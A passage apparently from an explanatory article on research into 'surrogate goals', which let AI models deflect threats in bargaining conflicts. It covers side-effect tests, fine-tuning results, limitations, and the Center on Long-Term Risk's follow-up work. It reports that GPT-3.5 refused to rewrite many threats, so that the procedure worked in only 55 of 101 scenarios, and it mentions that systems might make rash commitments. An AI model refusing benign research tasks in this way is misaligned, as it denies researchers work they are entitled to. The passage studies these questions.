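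The researchers also checked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which nobody made a threat but a model could stop money from burning. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices least, by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. It had little or no effect on the models' general ability. But GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the procedure gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

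These models are several generations old, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024. They also tested only the target of the threat. The method protects the target only if the rival believes in the surrogate goal and switches to the harmless threat, and we don't yet know whether a rival would.

Developers could accidentally rule out these methods. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a company that forbids its AI system to change its values without human approval. The rule is sensible, but it would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in a conflict if it could not reach anyone for approval. A system might also make a rash commitment that prevents a safer agreement later. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center has published a first brief report on whether current models would make such commitments and is building a benchmark of how well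 they reason about safe Pareto improvements.
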